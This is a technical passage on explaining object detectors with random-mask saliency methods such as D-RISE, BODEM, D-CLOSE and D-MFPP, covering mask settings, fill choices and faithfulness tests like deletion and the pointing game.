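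The cosine ignores confidence, and this does more harm when the cutoff is very low. Among thousands of raw candidates, one with class probabilities of (0.003, 0.0001, 0.0001) also has a cosine of 0.999 with the target. If its box is in the right place and the score has no objectness factor, a candidate that the detector effectively rejected gives the mask a weight near 1. Raw candidates therefore need a score that includes confidence, either in place of objectness or through the class score that *BSED* uses.

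### Separate maps for location and class

The full score doesn't show whether a region matters because hiding it moves the box or because hiding it changes the label. Scoring with one factor alone can separate these effects, provided that the factor comes from a sensible proposal.

Taking the maximum of each factor independently is misleading because the two maxima can come from different proposals. In the worked example, the highest IoU is 1.00, from C, and the highest cosine is 0.999, from B. The mask would look harmless on both maps, although no single proposal has both that location and that label. The highest cosine also shows only whether some proposal, anywhere in the image, resembles the target class. In a detector with thousands of candidates spread over the image, the highest IoU will stay high under almost any mask, because some candidate nearly always covers the target box.

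One solution is to find the best match with the full score and then record its factors separately. For proposal A, these are 0.82 for location and 0.88 for class. Summing the same masks weighted by each factor in turn produces two maps, one for location and one for class. However, the factors can change abruptly when a different proposal becomes the best match.

The other solution is to set a minimum for one property and measure the other. A location map uses the highest IoU among proposals whose confidence for the target class is at least some limit, such as 0.3. A class map uses the highest confidence for the target class among proposals with an IoU of at least 0.5. In the example, both values again come from A, 0.82 for location and 0.54 for class. Each map then has a definite meaning, such as "regions that keep a class 1 label on a box roughly here", but both depend on the chosen limits,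 so it helps to check whether small changes to each limit alter the map. Neither solution requires more runs of the detector.

The default version of YOLOv8 did not supply the class probabilities that D-RISE requires, so Andres and colleagues dropped the class term from the score and kept only location and objectness. On the example mask, this score would be highest for C, at 0.95, and the mask would receive more weight than under the full score even though the label changed. Comparing the target only with boxes that share its label avoids this whenever the detector returns labels.

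### SODEx, BODEM and the same mask

*Surrogate Object Detection Explainer (SODEx) with YOLOv4 and LIME* (2021) turns the detector into a classifier for one particular object, so that any explanation method for classifiers can work with it. The classifier runs the detector on the altered image and looks for detections of the target's class that have an IoU with the target above 0.4. If there are any, it takes the one with the highest IoU and returns its class score, which in YOLOv4 is the object probability times the class probability. Otherwise it returns zero. The paper calls this function a "surrogate binary classifier", though it outputs a score between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no. LIME then explains this score.

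Under this rule, a box with an IoU of 0.45 gets the same score as a perfect one with the same class score. SODEx therefore explains confidence in the label near a given place but does little to explain why the box has its exact edges. The paper suggests that a later version could include the box's deviation, and acknowledges that the function cannot guarantee that the score comes from the same object.

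The SODEx experiments used a YOLOv4 model fine-tuned to find people in COCO photographs. In the test images, the average pixel inside each detected box had more weight, positive or negative, than the average pixel outside it. The experiments showed no sign that other objects made a person easier to detect, although the paper's hypothesis was that a bicycle, for example, might help. However, the test images favoured this result, because each contained a person who filled between a third and two thirds of the picture, leaving relatively little context and plenty of evidence on the body itself. The result therefore can't be extended to distant pedestrians.

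*Model-agnostic explainable artificial intelligence for object detection in image data* (Moradi, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduces BODEM, a method that works with detectors that return only box coordinates. It was developed mainly for software testing, where detectors locate buttons and other controls in screenshots. BODEM finds the box closest to the target on the masked image and gives every hidden block an importance of 1 − IoU, where IoU is the overlap between that box and the target. It then averages each block's values over the masks that hid it. RISE makes the same comparison using the masks that show a pixel. BODEM also selects its masks differently, going from coarse blocks to fine ones.

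Moradi and colleagues count D-RISE's need for class probabilities and objectness as a limitation. The published formula does need both, but they are easy to drop, and MathWorks' function accepts an empty list for either. Without both factors, the score is the highest IoU, which equals one minus BODEM's importance for the same mask if "closest" means the highest IoU.

Moradi and colleagues report that BODEM did better than D-RISE and LIME on all three of their measures in tests on screen controls, aeroplanes and vehicles. Two of the measures were deletion and insertion tests that tracked only the IoU of the boxes. These tests favour BODEM because its maps use that same quantity, while D-RISE's maps also reflect the class, but they are fair evidence for someone who cares only about box coordinates.

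Applied to the example mask, the scores differ widely:

| Score | Proposal that determines it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| D-RISE, all three factors | A | 0.65 |
| IoU times objectness, as in Andres and colleagues | C | 0.95 |
| IoU times the target class's score, following *BSED* | A | 0.49 |
| SODEx | A | 0.54 |
| IoU only, or one minus BODEM's importance | C | 1.00 |

In the last row, BODEM would give every hidden block an importance of zero on this mask, because a box remains in exactly the right place. That is correct for a detector that outputs boxes without labels, but badly misleading for anyone who wants to know why the label is class 1.

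### Any box can be a target

D-RISE uses the target only for comparison with the proposals, so the target need not be something the detector found. Petsiuk and colleagues build a detection vector from any box and label. A person can draw a box around an object the detector missed, or give an existing box the label it should have had. The map then shows which regions, when visible, bring the output closer to that detection. Gradient methods cannot do this for a missed object because they have no output to start from.

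Access to the proposals matters even more for objects the detector missed. An object absent from the final detections on the original image will also be absent under most masks, so thresholded output gives almost every mask a weight near zero. The exceptions are masks that hid something preventing the detection, and a map built from them shows little about the evidence for the object.

Because D-RISE accepts any target, it will also produce a map for a box drawn around a blank wall. The weights in that map may range only from 0.01 to 0.03, mostly from noise, but after rescaling to run from 0 to 1, the map has the same bright colours as one whose weights ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. XAITK-Saliency warns that D-RISE maps tend to span a small range of values and advises users to check the colour scale. Printing the mean and range of the weights beside each map shows the difference.

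## Choosing the masks: size, number, shape and fill

Petsiuk and colleagues made most of their D-RISE maps with 5,000 masks, a 16 by 16 grid and a keep probability of 0.5. They chose these values heuristically, weighing computing time against how the maps looked. In *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection* (2023), Truong, Nguyen and colleagues found that D-RISE gave good maps only when they tuned it to each object, which is hard to do for thousands of images.

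### Grid size

A 16 by 16 grid on a 640-pixel image has cells about 40 pixels wide (42.5 after the enlargement step). An object 20 pixels wide is smaller than one cell, so a mask that hides it nearly always hides its immediate surroundings too, and the map can't separate the effect of one from the other.

The blur extends further than one cell. Suppose only one pixel matters and the score rises in proportion to its visibility. Interpolation spreads each cell's value into the neighbouring cells, and summing the masks spreads the pixel's importance again. Even with enough masks to remove all noise, the centred map shows a bump that falls to a quarter of its peak height one cell away and to zero two cells away. On the 640-pixel image, this bump is about 170 pixels across. Anyone looking for context should therefore discount colour within two cells (85 pixels) of a region that clearly matters.

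For some figures, Petsiuk and colleagues used a 30 by 30 grid, which halves the cell size to about 21 pixels. These maps have more speckles and need more masks. If an object's effect on the score is the sum of small contributions from its cells, the number of masks has to grow in proportion to the number of cells to keep the same signal-to-noise ratio. Going from 256 cells to 900 would then take roughly 17,600 masks instead of 5,000.

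Experiments with different grids have not found a consistent advantage for finer ones. Andres and colleagues tested three grids on photographs of a person working beside a robotic arm. They scored the maps with D-Deletion, a deletion test that tracks the confidence of boxes still overlapping the target, where lower scores are better. On images of 720 by 1280 pixels, the scores were 0.044 for a 16 by 16 grid, 0.051 for 8 by 8 and 0.050 for 4 by 4. On images half as wide and high, the 8 by 8 grid scored 0.100 and the 16 by 16 grid scored 0.170. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reports a similar test on classifiers that detect defects in manufactured products. Going from 8 by 8 to 16 by 16 worsened the deletion score for all four networks, in the worst case from 0.66 to 0.99. The test did not vary the number of masks, so extra noise may partly explain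 the worse scores.

Cells a third to a half as wide as the object are a reasonable starting point, since the object then covers four to nine of them. For a 20-pixel object on a 640-pixel image, this would require a grid of at least 64 by 64 and, by the same calculation, 80,000 masks. Two smaller runs are more practical. One uses the coarse grid on the whole image to look for distant context. The other masks only a window about 160 pixels wide around the object, which a 16 by 16 grid divides into 10-pixel cells. If the image is not square, the grid should have the same proportions as the image so that the cells are square. On a 1280 by 720 image, a 16 by 9 grid gives square cells, whereas a 16 by 16 grid gives cells 80 pixels wide and 45 high.

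Hidden areas can also be too small. When Andres and colleagues slid a single blank window of 32 or 64 pixels across the same photographs, they got maps for the robot's gripper but none for the people, because hiding such a small part of a person barely affected the detection.

### Keep probability

At $p = 0.5$, an object that covers nine cells is fully visible in one mask out of $2^9 = 512$, or about 10 of 5,000. At $p = 0.8$, it is fully visible in $0.8^9$, or 13 percent, of the masks, which is about 670. Both counts are lower in practice because the random shift usually makes an object three cells wide overlap four columns of cells.

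But a detector rarely needs to see the whole object. If any six of the nine cells are enough, the detection survives in 25 percent of the masks at $p = 0.5$ and in 91 percent at $p = 0.8$. The higher value would then be the worse choice, since most masks would leave the detection intact and reveal little. The higher value also hides each cell in only 1,000 of 5,000 masks, which makes the measured difference between showing and hiding the cell about 25 percent noisier than at $p = 0.5$.

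A pilot run of about 200 masks can be enough to choose the keep probability $p$. The map comes entirely from differences between the masks' weights, so a good $p$ produces a wide spread of weights. If most weights are close to zero, the masks are destroying the detection and $p$ should go up. If most are close to the score for the unmasked image, $p$ should go down or the cells should be larger.

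Changing $p$ also changes what importance means. At $p = 0.9$, a region's importance is its effect when nearly everything else is visible. At $p = 0.25$, the value Andres and colleagues used, it is the effect when three quarters of the rest is hidden. This favours parts that are almost sufficient on their own, and their maps for people concentrated on the head, as expected at such a low $p$. A tap that helps only when the basin is partly hidden would look unimportant at $p = 0.9$ and important at $p = 0.5$. Two maps are therefore comparable only if they share the same $p$. Some papers also define $p$ the other way round. In *D-CRISP* (Andres and Del Ser, 2025), for example, it is the share of pixels that a mask hides.

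### Running time

On an NVIDIA V100, a GPU from 2017, D-RISE took 70 seconds per image with YOLOv3 and 170 with Faster R-CNN, or 14 and 34 milliseconds per masked image. At these rates, 1,000 images would take 19 hours with YOLOv3 and 47 with Faster R-CNN.

The MathWorks example processed 16,384 masks in 35.5 seconds, or 2.2 milliseconds per mask. At that rate, 5,000 masks take 11 seconds per image, and 1,000 images take three hours. The two rates are hard to compare because the detector, image size and software differ, so it is better to time 100 masked images on the actual system and estimate the total from that. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) lists batching, parallel use of graphics cards and stratified sampling as ways to reduce RISE's computing time.

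Stratified sampling covers the possible masks more evenly than chance would. A simple version for $p = 0.5$ pairs each mask with its complement, which shows exactly what the mask hides. Every pixel then has the same total visibility, which removes the error from uneven visibility.

Making the masks also takes time. Andres and Del Ser needed about 78 seconds to generate 5,000 random masks on a machine with a V100, longer than YOLOv3 took to process that many masked images in the D-RISE experiments. Random masks don't depend on the image, so the same set can be used for a whole dataset. Storing 5,000 masks of 640 by 640 pixels takes about 8 gigabytes at four bytes per value, but the 16 by 16 grids they are made from fit in 160 kilobytes and can be enlarged when needed. When maps made with the same masks are averaged over many images, part of the sampling noise falls in the same places every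 time and doesn't average out. Using a new set of masks every few images avoids this.

### When to stop

On the COCO validation images, Andres and Del Ser compared D-RISE maps made with 5,000 masks and with 500. The highest point of the map fell inside the target box for 91 percent of detections with 5,000 masks and for only 74 percent with 500. Averages like these do not show whether one particular map has enough masks. Comparing maps from two independent halves of the masks does:

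1. Run the detector on 1,000 masks. Use the odd-numbered masks for map A and the even-numbered ones for map B, and centre both maps.
2. Calculate the correlation $r$ between A and B. If the question is about context, leave out the target box and a margin of two cells, because a strong signal from the object can produce a high correlation even when everything outside the box is noise.
3. Stop when $2r/(1+r)$, the expected correlation between two complete runs, reaches a level chosen in advance. A level of 0.9 requires $r$ to be about 0.82.
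4. Otherwise, estimate how many masks are needed from the rule that $r/(1-r)$ grows in proportion to the number of masks.

For example, suppose the two halves correlate at 0.5 after 2,000 masks. Then $r/(1-r)$ is 1 for a map made from 1,000 masks. A correlation of 0.9 between complete runs requires a ratio of 9, so the full map needs about 9,000 masks. If the correlation is still near zero after several thousand masks, the region probably has little effect and more masks are unlikely to help. If masks come in complementary pairs, each pair must stay in the same half, because otherwise the halves are not independent.

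Moradi and colleagues instead measure stability by running each method three times on the same image and averaging the Euclidean distances between the maps. On vehicles, the distance was 17.4 for D-RISE, 12.1 for LIME and 6.4 for their own method, BODEM. These numbers probably exaggerate BODEM's advantage, because Euclidean distance shrinks when a map's values are small or mostly zero, and BODEM sets large areas to zero. Correlation does not depend on the scale of the values. Neither measure shows that a map is right, since a very coarse grid will give almost the same blurred map every time.

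### Superpixels at several scales: D-CLOSE

Square cells ignore the contents of the image. A cell on the edge of a cat contains some cat and some sofa, and every mask hides or shows them together. Superpixels follow the edges in the image and can keep the two apart. D-CLOSE, the method that Truong and colleagues propose, uses them at five scales:

1. SLIC, a fast segmentation algorithm, divides the image into about 150, 300, 600, 1,200 and 2,400 superpixels. On a 640-pixel image these are roughly 52 pixels across at the coarsest level and 13 at the finest.
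2. For each level, the method generates 800 masks by showing or hiding each superpixel at random, then enlarges the masks and crops them at a random offset, as RISE does.
3. It runs the detector on all 4,000 masked images and weights each mask by the D-RISE similarity score.
4. For each level, it adds up the weighted masks and divides the result, pixel by pixel, by a density map, the sum of the masks without their weights, to correct for uneven visibility.
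5. It fuses the five maps $S_1, \dots, S_5$ one after another: $A_1 = (S_1 + S_2)\,S_2$, then $A_k = (A_{k-1} + S_{k+1})\,S_{k+1}$ up to $A_4$, which is the final map.

Truong and colleagues compared D-CLOSE with D-RISE on the COCO validation images, using the YOLOX detector, and measured how much each component contributed. In the table, sparsity measures how concentrated a map is, the next column gives the share of the map's total that lies inside the box, and the last column is the insertion score minus the deletion score. Higher is better in all three.

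| Version | Sparsity | Share inside the box | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 4.4 | 11.2% | 76.9% |
| Superpixels only | 3.4 | 12.3% | 87.3% |
| Superpixels and density map | 3.9 | 13.4% | 87.4% |
| Superpixels and fusion | 22.0 | 32.5% | 88.1% |
| All three (D-CLOSE) | 25.0 | 35.5% | 88.1% |

Truong and colleagues conclude that fusion has the greatest influence on the result. It does for sparsity and for the share inside the box, but most of that gain could come from higher contrast. Suppose all five levels give an important region 0.7 and an irrelevant one 0.4, as in the four-cell example. The fusion formula turns these values into 1.41 and 0.27. The irrelevant region falls from 57 percent of the important region's value to 19 percent, although the map contains no new information and ranks the regions in the same order. Insertion and deletion depend only on the ranking,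 and on those metrics fusion adds less than one point, while superpixels add more than ten.

Even those ten points may come from the number of scales rather than the shape of the superpixels. The first version in the table already uses five scales, while D-RISE uses one, and Truong and colleagues did not test square grids at several scales. Andres and Del Ser suggest, as future work, generating RISE masks at several resolutions.

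Two details of the published method need checking against the code. The first is the enlargement setting, which Truong and colleagues give as 2.2. Taken literally, their formula then makes each mask 3.2 times as wide and high as the image before cropping. The cropped mask would be a magnified fragment whose edges no longer match those in the image, which would defeat the purpose of using superpixels. The second is the order of the levels, which matters because the last map multiplies everything before it. Truong and colleagues write that the fusion gives priority to detail, but Andres and Del Ser describe it as giving more weight to the coarse levels.

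On an NVIDIA T4 graphics card, D-CLOSE took 70 seconds per object and D-RISE took 98.7 seconds, so D-CLOSE was 1.4 times as fast. A factor of 1.25 comes from D-CLOSE using 4,000 masks instead of 5,000. Both methods can reuse their detector runs for every object in an image, so the total time need not grow in proportion to the number of objects.

### D-MFPP and mixed masks

Andres and colleagues built a simpler method, D-MFPP, from a 2020 method for classifiers called MFPP. It also hides random superpixels at several scales, but it adds up the weighted masks without D-CLOSE's fusion. They tested it with YOLOv8 on two robotics datasets. The photographs of a person and a robotic arm number 96, of which 18 were for testing. The other dataset has only seven overhead pictures of battery assembly, and Andres and colleagues made maps for all seven, including those used for training. These are the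 D-Deletion scores:

| Dataset and method | 500 masks | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and robot, D-RISE | 0.070 | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.039 |
| Person and robot, D-MFPP | 0.051 | 0.068 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Battery assembly, D-RISE | 0.078 | 0.070 | 0.043 | 0.034 |
| Battery assembly, D-MFPP | 0.071 | 0.063 | 0.043 | 0.041 |

D-MFPP scores slightly better than D-RISE in three of the four comparisons with 500 or 1,000 masks, but D-RISE scores better with 10,000. Andres and colleagues attribute this to superpixels, which can join relevant pixels to irrelevant ones that more masks cannot separate. The differences are small and come from few images, so they are weak evidence. D-MFPP's score on the first dataset even gets worse between 500 and 1,000 masks.

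Andres and colleagues also varied the detector, using D-RISE maps. The large, medium, small and nano versions of YOLOv8 scored 0.157, 0.044, 0.229 and 0.093, with no clear trend by model size. When they retrained the detector on smaller images, the score rose from 0.044 at 720 by 1280 pixels to 0.170 at half that width and height, then fell to 0.076 at a quarter. They conclude that larger images give more faithful maps. However, each image size had its own detector, and the scores differ as much between versions of YOLOv8 as between image sizes, so the particular detector could be the cause. The nano version runs in half the time, but its maps explain only the nano version, so they can't replace maps of a larger model that is in actual use.

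Andres and Del Ser ran a much larger comparison on COCO's 5,000 validation images. With 5,000 masks each, D-MFPP scored 0.118, D-CLOSE 0.139 and D-RISE 0.228. With 500 masks, D-MFPP scored 0.137, still much better than D-RISE with 5,000. D-MFPP also did slightly better than D-CLOSE, which supports the view that fusion mainly changes the contrast.

Andres and Del Ser's method, D-CRISP, mixes superpixel masks with ordinary random ones. With a quarter of the masks random, it scored 0.119, almost the same as D-MFPP. Its advantage is speed, because random masks can be reused while superpixel masks must be regenerated for every image. But they timed only mask generation, and with a slow detector the saving may be a small part of the total running time.

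One of their examples shows how superpixels can mislead. YOLOv8 detected a person's reflection in a mirror, and the superpixel methods highlighted the whole mirror, although the person filled less than 30 percent of it. The D-RISE map focused on the head. Someone who saw only the superpixel maps might conclude that the detector used the mirror frame as context. When a superpixel map suggests that context matters, running the detector with a few thousand square masks is a useful check.

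### Coarse-to-fine masking

With a fixed set of masks, most runs of the detector test parts of the image that don't affect the detection. Coarse-to-fine methods start with large blocks and subdivide only those that affected the detection. GSM-HM (2022) did this for detectors that output objectness scores, and BODEM does it using only box coordinates.

In their experiments, Moradi and colleagues started BODEM with blocks of 128 by 128 pixels. Each mask hides one block, called the seed, and a random half of its neighbours. From these masks, BODEM computes each block's importance, the average of 1 − IoU. At each new level, it halves the block width, chooses seeds more often where importance was high, and ignores blocks that scored zero. The blocks are 4 pixels wide at the sixth level. If a block has an effect at the new level, its value becomes 0.3 times the old value plus 0.7 times the new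 one; otherwise, it becomes 0.2 times the old value.

These masks disturb the image less than RISE masks do. They affect an area at most 384 pixels wide at the first level and 52 at the last, and the rest of the image stays visible. However, BODEM discards any block with an importance of zero and never reconsiders it. Suppose a detector can detect a sink from either the tap or a soap dispenser alone, and the two are on opposite sides of the basin. If no first-level mask hides both, each appears irrelevant and BODEM discards them.

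Coarse-to-fine masking also saves less computation when an image contains many objects. It places later masks according to how important each block is for one target, so each target needs its own detector runs, while D-RISE covers all targets with one set of runs. Moradi and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated masking takes a lot of computation, especially for large images. Coarse-to-fine masking is most useful for a detailed map of one object.

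### What replaces the hidden pixels

In general, a masked image blends the original $I$ with a fill $B$:

$$I' = M \odot I + (1 - M) \odot B$$

Setting $B = 0$ gives the D-RISE formula. Zero is black unless the software subtracts the average colour of the training images before applying the mask, in which case zero is that average colour.

The fill affects what the saliency map measures. A black fill measures how the detection changes when a black patch covers the region. A blurred fill removes fine detail but keeps colour and rough layout. It may show that the texture of grass matters for detecting a cow, but it can miss the effect of a green background, because the background stays green. The blur must also be strong enough to make the object itself unrecognisable.

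With a generated fill, a generative model paints plausible content into the masked region, and the test measures how the detector's output changes when something else that fits the scene replaces that region. If half a bus is still visible, the generative model may paint the other half back, and the hidden half then appears unimportant. Generating thousands of fills per image also takes far more computation than filling the regions with black.

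Any fill can introduce evidence of its own. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches in ImageNet photographs and tested ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier. Its predictions shifted towards classes that resemble the pattern of holes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, even when the least important patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions had little to do with its content. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that removing pixels at random can disturb a prediction more than removing them in an orderly way, because the random pattern adds information.

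Jain and colleagues also made LIME explanations for ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours. The regions ranked most important agreed across colours hardly more than randomly chosen regions would. In a test that removed those regions, LIME explanations of the network did no better than random ones.

They largely avoided the problem with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, by leaving out the hidden patches altogether. This requires access to the model's internals and would not work for the original DETR, whose transformer receives features from a convolutional network. Training with half the patches missing also made ResNet-50 much more stable, but it produces a different model from the one to be explained.

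These experiments used classifiers and sharp-edged patches, so the size of the effect on D-RISE maps is uncertain. D-RISE is partly protected because its score ignores a false "television" that appears in a black area far from the target, but a false object at the target's location still counts. If the target is a television, a dark patch over it may keep the score high and make the screen look unimportant. Superpixels have a further weakness, since hiding one that covers a whole bottle can leave a bottle-shaped hole.

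The same two halves of the masks can be used to test the fill directly. The test runs half A with a black fill and half B with both black and blurred fills. If the black-fill map from A agrees well with the black-fill map from B but poorly with the blurred-fill map from B, the difference comes from the fill. Regions that stand out with both fills are safer to report. The test adds 50 percent to the running time.

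### Software

MathWorks' *drise* function for MATLAB, Microsoft's vision explanation package and XAITK-Saliency all implement D-RISE. Researchers have also published code for most variants. Andres and colleagues provide D-RISE, D-MFPP and D-Deletion in one repository, and there is separate code for D-CRISP, D-CLOSE and BODEM. The grid, $p$, the fill, the confidence cutoff and whether the software centres or rescales the map are worth checking before comparing maps from different packages, because any of these can change the map more than the choice of method does.

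### Common problems and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Speckle, or blotches about a cell wide | Too few masks for the grid, or no correction for uneven visibility | Centre the map, compare two halves, then add masks or use larger cells |
| Blocky halo around the object | Cells too large for the target | Use smaller cells in a window around it, and discount colour within two cells |
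| Flat map, with nearly all weights close to zero | The masks or the confidence cutoff remove the detection | Raise $p$ or lower the cutoff |
| Flat map, with nearly all weights close to the unmasked score | Hidden areas are too small, or other parts of the image make up for them | Lower $p$ or use larger cells |
| Bright colours, but a tiny range of weights | Rescaling has stretched noise over the full colour scale | Show the range of weights beside the map |
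| Colour on a neighbour of the same class | The neighbour's box supplied the best match | Record the winning boxes and set a minimum IoU |
| One large surface highlighted evenly | A superpixel joins relevant and irrelevant pixels | Use more superpixels or repeat with square cells |
| Similar blotches on maps of different images | The same masks were reused | Centre the maps and change the masks regularly |
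| Different regions highlighted with different fills | The fill adds evidence of its own | Report only regions that stand out with both fills |

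## Testing whether a map is faithful

A map can be free of noise and come out the same on every run, yet still misrepresent the detector. Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the detector uses, rather than what people expect it to use. The correct map for an ordinary trained detector is unknown, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They check whether the map's highest point lies on the object, how the output changes as they remove pixels in the map's order of importance, whether the map changes when the detector's weights do, and whether people find the map convincing.

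### The pointing game

The pointing game checks whether the highest point of a map lies on the object. The peak counts as a hit if it falls inside the human-drawn box or, in a stricter version, inside the object's outline. The score is the fraction of maps with a hit. The test needs no further runs of the model, and it catches gross failures, such as a map for one person that peaks on another.

The weakness of the pointing game is that the annotation records only where the object is, not what the model used. In the RISE paper, Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If a classifier recognises the car partly by the road, a map that peaks on the road may be correct, but the pointing game counts it as a miss. The test therefore measures faithfulness only for a model that relies on the object itself, and the user often wants to find out whether it does.

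Detectors pose a further problem because the box is part of their output. A map that simply put a bright spot in the middle of every predicted box would score close to 100 percent for an accurate detector, although it would contain no information about which pixels the detector used.

A variant, the energy-based pointing game, measures the share of the map's total that lies inside the box. If the map is not centred, this share depends heavily on the object's size. Suppose the box covers 10 percent of the image, and the map has a value of 0.7 inside it and 0.4, the value for no effect, everywhere else. The share inside the box is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.36), or 16 percent. Centring the map by subtracting 0.4 everywhere raises the share to 100 percent. Andres and colleagues give an uncentred formula for their maps. In their photographs of a person and a robotic arm, every D-RISE map for the arm's small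 gripper peaked inside the gripper's box, but only 1.1 percent of the total lay there.

### Deletion and insertion

For RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that do not use human annotations. Deletion has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest value in the map to the lowest.
2. Run the model on the unaltered image and record the score.
3. Set the next batch of pixels to zero, run the model again and record the new score. Repeat until no pixels are left.
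4. Plot the score against the fraction of pixels removed and calculate the area under the curve.

If the map ranks the pixels the model relies on highest, deleting pixels in that order makes the score drop early, and the area under the curve is small. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so with a good map the score rises early and the area is large.

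Take a deletion test with four steps, and two maps of the same image:

| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, first map | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Score, second map | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |

The area is the width of each step times the average of the scores at its two ends, added up over the steps. This gives 0.25 × (0.70 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.30 for the first map and 0.63 for the second. The first map's smaller area means it is better at finding pixels the model needs.

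The area also depends on the step size and the model, not just the map. A score that falls from 1 to zero at the first step gives an area of 0.125 with steps of 25 percent, but 0.005 with steps of 1 percent. A curve with the same shape that starts at 0.5 has half the area. Petsiuk and colleagues found better insertion scores on ResNet50 than on VGG16, but worse deletion scores for all four methods they tested. They write that their results are better for ResNet50 because it is the better classifier, which fits only the insertion scores. A network that stays confident on damaged images raises both curves, which improves the insertion score and worsens the deletion score. Areas can therefore be compared between methods on one model, but not between models.

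The insertion test adds pixels to a blurred background because pixels added to a plain one form patches with sharp outlines, and a classifier may mistake an oval patch for a balloon. Blurring makes this less likely, and it raised the insertion scores of all the methods. The deletion test does not use blur because a good classifier can usually infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so the score would hardly fall.

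The *Supplementary material* to the D-RISE paper adapts the tests to detectors by replacing the class probability with the similarity score. The curve therefore falls if the box moves or the label changes. The D-RISE insertion test starts from an empty image instead of a blurred one, so its scores are not comparable with those in the RISE paper.

### Results for RISE and D-RISE

On ImageNet with ResNet50, RISE had the best deletion score, 0.108, against 0.122 for LIME, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for sliding-window occlusion. It also had the best insertion score, 0.727, while the others scored between 0.662 and 0.694. RISE came first on both tests with VGG16 too. In the pointing game, it beat all the white-box methods on VGG16, but on ResNet50 it came slightly behind CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, with 88.9 percent against 90.6 on one dataset and 55.6 against 58.4 on the other.

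For D-RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues tested maps of all the detections that YOLOv3 produced on COCO's 2017 validation images:

| Method | Pointing game, box | Pointing game, outline | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.046 | 0.46 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.076 | 0.41 |
| D-RISE | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.044 | 0.56 |

About 12 percent of the D-RISE maps peaked inside the box but off the object. In some of these cases the detector may really be using the background close to the object, and in others the peak may come from the blur of a 16 by 16 grid.

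D-RISE and plain gradients score almost the same on deletion. One possible reason is that good maps can differ only slightly on this test. If an object covers 4 percent of the image and removing it ends the detection, any map that ranks the object's pixels first scores between 0 and 0.04, whatever order it puts them in. Another possible reason is that gradients pick out the individual pixels to which the output is most sensitive. Removing these scattered pixels may break a detection while leaving most of the image's content intact. Adding the same pixels to an empty image doesn't produce a recognisable object, which would explain why D-RISE leads more clearly on insertion.

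The table is weak evidence that D-RISE is better than white-box methods in general. Gradients and Grad-CAM were designed for classifiers, and in this comparison they explained only the class probability of each detection, while D-RISE's similarity score also measures the position of the box. Petsiuk and colleagues mention two white-box methods built for SSD, another one-stage detector, but did not include them in the comparison. The results do show that a method designed for classifiers does badly when applied unchanged to one entry of a detection vector.

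### Several objects of one class

Tracking a detector's highest confidence for the target's class anywhere in the image makes the deletion test misleading when the image contains a second object of that class. Andres and colleagues illustrate this with two people beside a robotic arm. After the 10 percent of pixels most important for detecting one person are deleted, the class score stays high because the detector still finds the other person, so the map seems to have failed even though it picked out the right pixels.

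Their remedy, D-Deletion, counts only boxes near the target. After step $k$, the score is

$$\max_j \; O_j^k \cdot \mathbb{1}[C_j^k = C_t] \cdot \mathbb{1}[\mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j^k) > \gamma]$$

$O_j^k$ is the confidence of box $j$ on the altered image, $C_j^k$ its label and $L_j^k$ its position. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a minimum overlap the user chooses. The area under this curve is the D-Deletion score. A related measure, D-Min-Subset, is the smallest percentage of pixels whose removal makes the detection lose its label or position.

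The difference is largest on the seven pictures of battery assembly, which show several identical batteries at once:

| Method | Deletion, single batteries | D-Deletion, single batteries | Deletion, average of five classes | D-Deletion, average of five classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| RISE | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| D-RISE | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

LIME has the best average deletion score, but D-RISE has the best average D-Deletion score. On average, removing 2.8 percent of the pixels, chosen using D-RISE, was enough to end the detection of a given battery. The comparison is uneven because LIME and RISE produced one map for the whole class and could not single out one battery. In their comparison of mask types, Andres and colleagues also report an average D-Deletion score of 0.043 for D-RISE on the same pictures, apparently with the same settings,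 so a gap of 0.01 between two methods means little.

D-Deletion also exposes a second problem, which is that the deletion itself may well have caused false detections of the gripper. Each photograph of the person and robot contains at most one gripper, so the two scores should be nearly equal for that class. They were 0.28 and 0.006 for D-RISE, and 0.47 and 0.03 for LIME. The excess can only come from boxes labelled "gripper" that did not overlap the real gripper enough to count. The detector gave these boxes a confidence of at least 0.7, since Andres and colleagues ignored detections below that threshold.

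Like the thresholded scores for masks, D-Deletion mainly measures whether the detection persists. A box that moves away from the target keeps its full score until its overlap falls to $\gamma$, and then counts as zero. The similarity score gives a more informative curve for questions about the exact edges of a box.

### Altered images are unlike training images

After a few steps of deletion, an image no longer resembles anything in the detector's training data. The score may fall because the missing pixels mattered or because the holes themselves disrupt the model, and the area under the deletion curve doesn't distinguish between these causes. The disruption can be large, as when Jain and colleagues' classifier labelled photographs with parts blacked out as crossword puzzles.

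*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reports how much the fill can change a ranking, though for classifiers and not detectors. The experiments used four networks that recognise patterns of defects on semiconductor wafers, each with an explanation method suited to its design. For ViT-Tiny, a vision transformer, this was Attention Rollout, which combines the network's attention weights over all its layers to estimate how much each patch contributes. The other three networks used Grad-CAM. These are the deletion scores for 198 images:

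| Network and method | Fill of zeros | Blurred fill |
|---|---|---|
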